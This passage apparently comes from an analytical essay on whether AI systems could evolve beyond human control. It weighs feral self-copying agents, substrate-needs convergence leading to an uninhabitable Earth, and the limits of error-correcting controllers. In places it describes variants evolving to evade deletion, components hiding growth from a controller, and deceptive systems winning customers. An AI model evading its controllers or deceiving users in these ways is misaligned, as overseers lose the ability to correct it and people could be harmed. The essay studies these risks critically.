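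Both sides are partly right, because one is talking about broad predictions and the other about detailed ones. Epidemiologists could predict that an animal virus would eventually cause another pandemic, but not which virus or when. That broad forecast is enough to justify a ban on risky trade in wild animals, but making a vaccine in advance requires knowing which virus to target.

Müller and colleagues argue for acting early because the worst outcome is so bad, and cite the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Boudry replies that the principle leaves out the benefits people lose by delaying a technology such as nuclear power, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents.

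### Computer viruses

Boudry expects that AI systems will probably go feral at some point, by accident or through malice, and that people would find it very hard to eliminate them all. But Boudry doesn't expect a catastrophe, because computer viruses have spread for decades without one. Hackers write new viruses, some of which change their own code, but defenders update their software long before every computer is infected. Defenders could also use tame AI systems to hunt feral ones.

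The experiment tests only part of the prediction. Boudry and Friederich themselves cite most computer viruses as an example of copying without inherited variation. A virus that scrambles its code to avoid recognition usually still does the same thing, and viruses improve mainly because people rewrite them. Their history shows that defenders can keep up with human virus writers, but it is much weaker evidence about software that produces and inherits its own improvements.

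### Machines that maintain themselves

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a much stronger prediction, which they call substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, such as silicon or living tissue. *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to machine ecosystems that can sustain themselves without people. According to the theory, any such ecosystem will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things, whatever goals its designers gave it.

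Ellen's *The Control Problem* and a later summary, *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, contain the main steps of the argument:

1. Hardware wears out, so self-sufficient machines must make their own replacement parts. They are a changing population of components, and learning keeps changing their software too.
2. No system can measure, model and correct everything its components do to their surroundings.
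3. Some new or altered components will therefore have unintended effects, and some of those effects will help the components to last or multiply.
4. Selection makes such components more common.
5. To keep serving its original goals, the system would need more control over its components than any system can have.
6. Components that promote their own growth therefore gradually replace those that serve the original goals.
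7. Machines and living things need different conditions. Making silicon chips, for example, takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.
8. Self-sustaining machines can outcompete living things, so they will keep changing the planet to suit machines until nothing else can live there.

The system doesn't have to want any of this. Toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite, can make a rat lose its fear of the smell of cats, which helps the parasite get into a cat. Ellen uses this example to show that something very simple can redirect a much more capable host without understanding anything.

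Chaos supports the claims about control. The summary contrasts a gas, whose molecules' motions average out to a predictable pressure, with three bodies orbiting one another, whose paths are chaotic. If the effects of a machine ecosystem are more like the three bodies, a disturbance too small to measure could become large before the controller notices it.

Some of the disturbances come from physical uncertainty. Ellen mentions noise, uneven hardware wear and quantum jumps between transistor parts a few nanometres apart, which might alter stored code after the controller has checked it. A component's effects can also spread beyond the machine while it is being checked, and the checking software needs checking too. Heat, a cosmic ray or a design mistake could also cause an error that nobody notices, so quantum chance isn't essential here.

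Landry estimates that selection among machine components would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen's reasons are that machines could reuse existing software, copy code quickly and build new hardware within months, and that they would have to change the Earth a great deal to suit themselves. These are reasons to think machines would evolve faster than animals, but they don't establish the 500-year figure.

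### Could anything stop the drift?

Critics and supporters agree that step 5 is the crux. The summary doesn't include a proof of it, and *The Control Problem* leaves out the formal reasoning.

One objection is that a powerful AI system with good values would foresee the problem and choose a different course. Ellen answers that this assumes the system can control its effects, which is the point in dispute. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough*, a critic compares such a system to a villager who learns he will turn into a werewolf and kills himself to protect his neighbours. A supporter replies that the system might have other goals that give it a reason to continue, or might never have cared about people. That reply changes the question, since the theory is supposed to hold even for a system that begins with good values.

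Other critics rely on error correction, in which many copies of a program could check one another and shut down any that had changed. If five independent checks each miss one error in a thousand, all five will miss only one in a million billion (1,000^5). Ellen accepts that this works well for individual bits, but argues that it is much harder to recognise an error in what a learning system does. If one error in a million is of a kind that none of the checks is designed to detect, at least one in a million will get through, however many similar checks the designers add. The harmful variants that survived correction would also be those best at avoiding detection.

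A defender of the theory gives the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, although the company and its regulator both had procedures to prevent such failures. The example shows that control can fail, but not that failures must accumulate, because investigators can study one accident and prevent the next.

Critics have also suggested that machines could develop a culture of restraint. Most Hindus in India, for example, don't eat beef, though they could. Ellen answers that people and cows need nearly the same surroundings, which isn't true of people and machines. Ellen also argues that people would survive only if almost every machine showed restraint. That requirement is too strict if the restrained majority can stop the rest, as police do in human societies.

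Finally, an AI system might switch to biological material, or keep most of its machinery on other planets. Ellen says that the theory would apply only partly, or not at all, to a system built like living tissue, but would still apply to standardised biological components. Ellen therefore concedes that there may be a way out, although a system would have to keep enough control over itself to take it.

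The controller's task may also be easier than step 5 suggests. To prevent evolution, it needs to track only the changes that later components inherit, not every effect of every component. Suppose a factory makes every part from a protected master design. A worn part may behave strangely, but its replacement won't inherit the fault unless the fault alters the design or the factory. Ellen's argument is stronger for software that has to keep learning, because nobody can protect all of it from change.

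Imperfect control doesn't by itself make disaster inevitable, because the risk also depends on the timescale and on whether safeguards improve. If the chance of an irreversible loss of control stays at one in a million each year, it is certain to happen eventually, but the chance of it happening within 500 years is only 0.05 per cent. If safeguards improve so that the yearly chance halves every century, the total chance over all future time is about one in 5,000.

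### Can an unpredictable process have a predictable end?

Calling evolution unpredictable is consistent with forecasting where it will lead, because steady selection can outweigh chance in the long run, as a casino's edge does at roulette.

Suppose selection raises a trait by 0.1 units per generation, while chance moves it by about 1 unit up or down. After one generation, the direction of change is close to a coin toss. After 10,000 generations, selection has added 1,000 units and chance has typically moved the total by only about 100, so the direction can be predicted almost with certainty, even though no single step could be.

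Now suppose the direction of selection is reset at random every 100 generations. Each period adds or subtracts 10 units, and over 100 periods these changes mostly cancel out. The trait ends up about 140 units from where it started, with equal chances of being above or below. To predict the direction of change, a forecaster must therefore know what selection favours and have good reason to think it will continue to favour it.

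Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's forecast for ecosystems does well on this test. If AI systems copy themselves freely and people keep trying to delete them, variants that are harder to delete will tend to spread for as long as the attempts continue. The forecast doesn't include a date or the way the variants will avoid deletion. Their use of resources is harder to predict. Some of Tierra's programs evolved to be much smaller than their ancestor, so each copy of an AI system might also come to need less computing power, even while the whole population used more.

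Their forecast for breeding is less certain. Developers will probably keep selecting for intelligence, but the loss of control would be a side effect of that selection. To predict it, a forecaster would need to know how closely intelligence and controllability are linked, and whether developers would select against systems that were hard to control.

Hendrycks's prediction has a similar weakness. Competition between companies is likely to persist, but it doesn't always favour the same traits. For example, a deceptive system can succeed if it wins customers or fail if it drives them away.

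Boudry and Friederich can predict that AI will stay docile as long as people control its copying and prefer docile systems. They admit that nobody can say exactly which pressures regulations, safety rules and consumers will create. Their argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks selfish AI is inevitable, but a weak basis for predicting that selfish AI won't evolve.

Boudry's forecast about feral AI depends on a different pressure, the one on parasites to spare their hosts. He says it would be very hard to predict details such as which kinds would cause trouble, but that as a general pattern parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite benefits from sparing its host only if a living host helps it to spread. Hickinbotham and colleagues note that in models of early life, parasites would drive the whole population to extinction if nothing kept some of the hosts apart. A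 forecaster would therefore need to know how much feral AI depended on people and how easily it could move between computers.

Landry and Ellen's argument requires the steadiest selection pressure of all, because selection would have to keep favouring growth for centuries while a very capable controller tried to change what selection favoured. If the controller reliably destroyed any component that grew without permission, such growth would be a disadvantage. Components might then evolve to hide their growth, or those that stayed within their limits might do best.

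Landry and Ellen's use of chaos also causes a difficulty. If the long-run direction of selection is as unpredictable as the paths of three orbiting bodies, nobody can know that it leads to a dead planet. If it is predictable, like the pressure of a gas, the controller can predict it too and start correcting the drift early. They could reply that foreseeing something doesn't mean being able to prevent it, as with ageing. But limits on prediction alone can't show that the drift is impossible to correct, so they would need a further argument for that.
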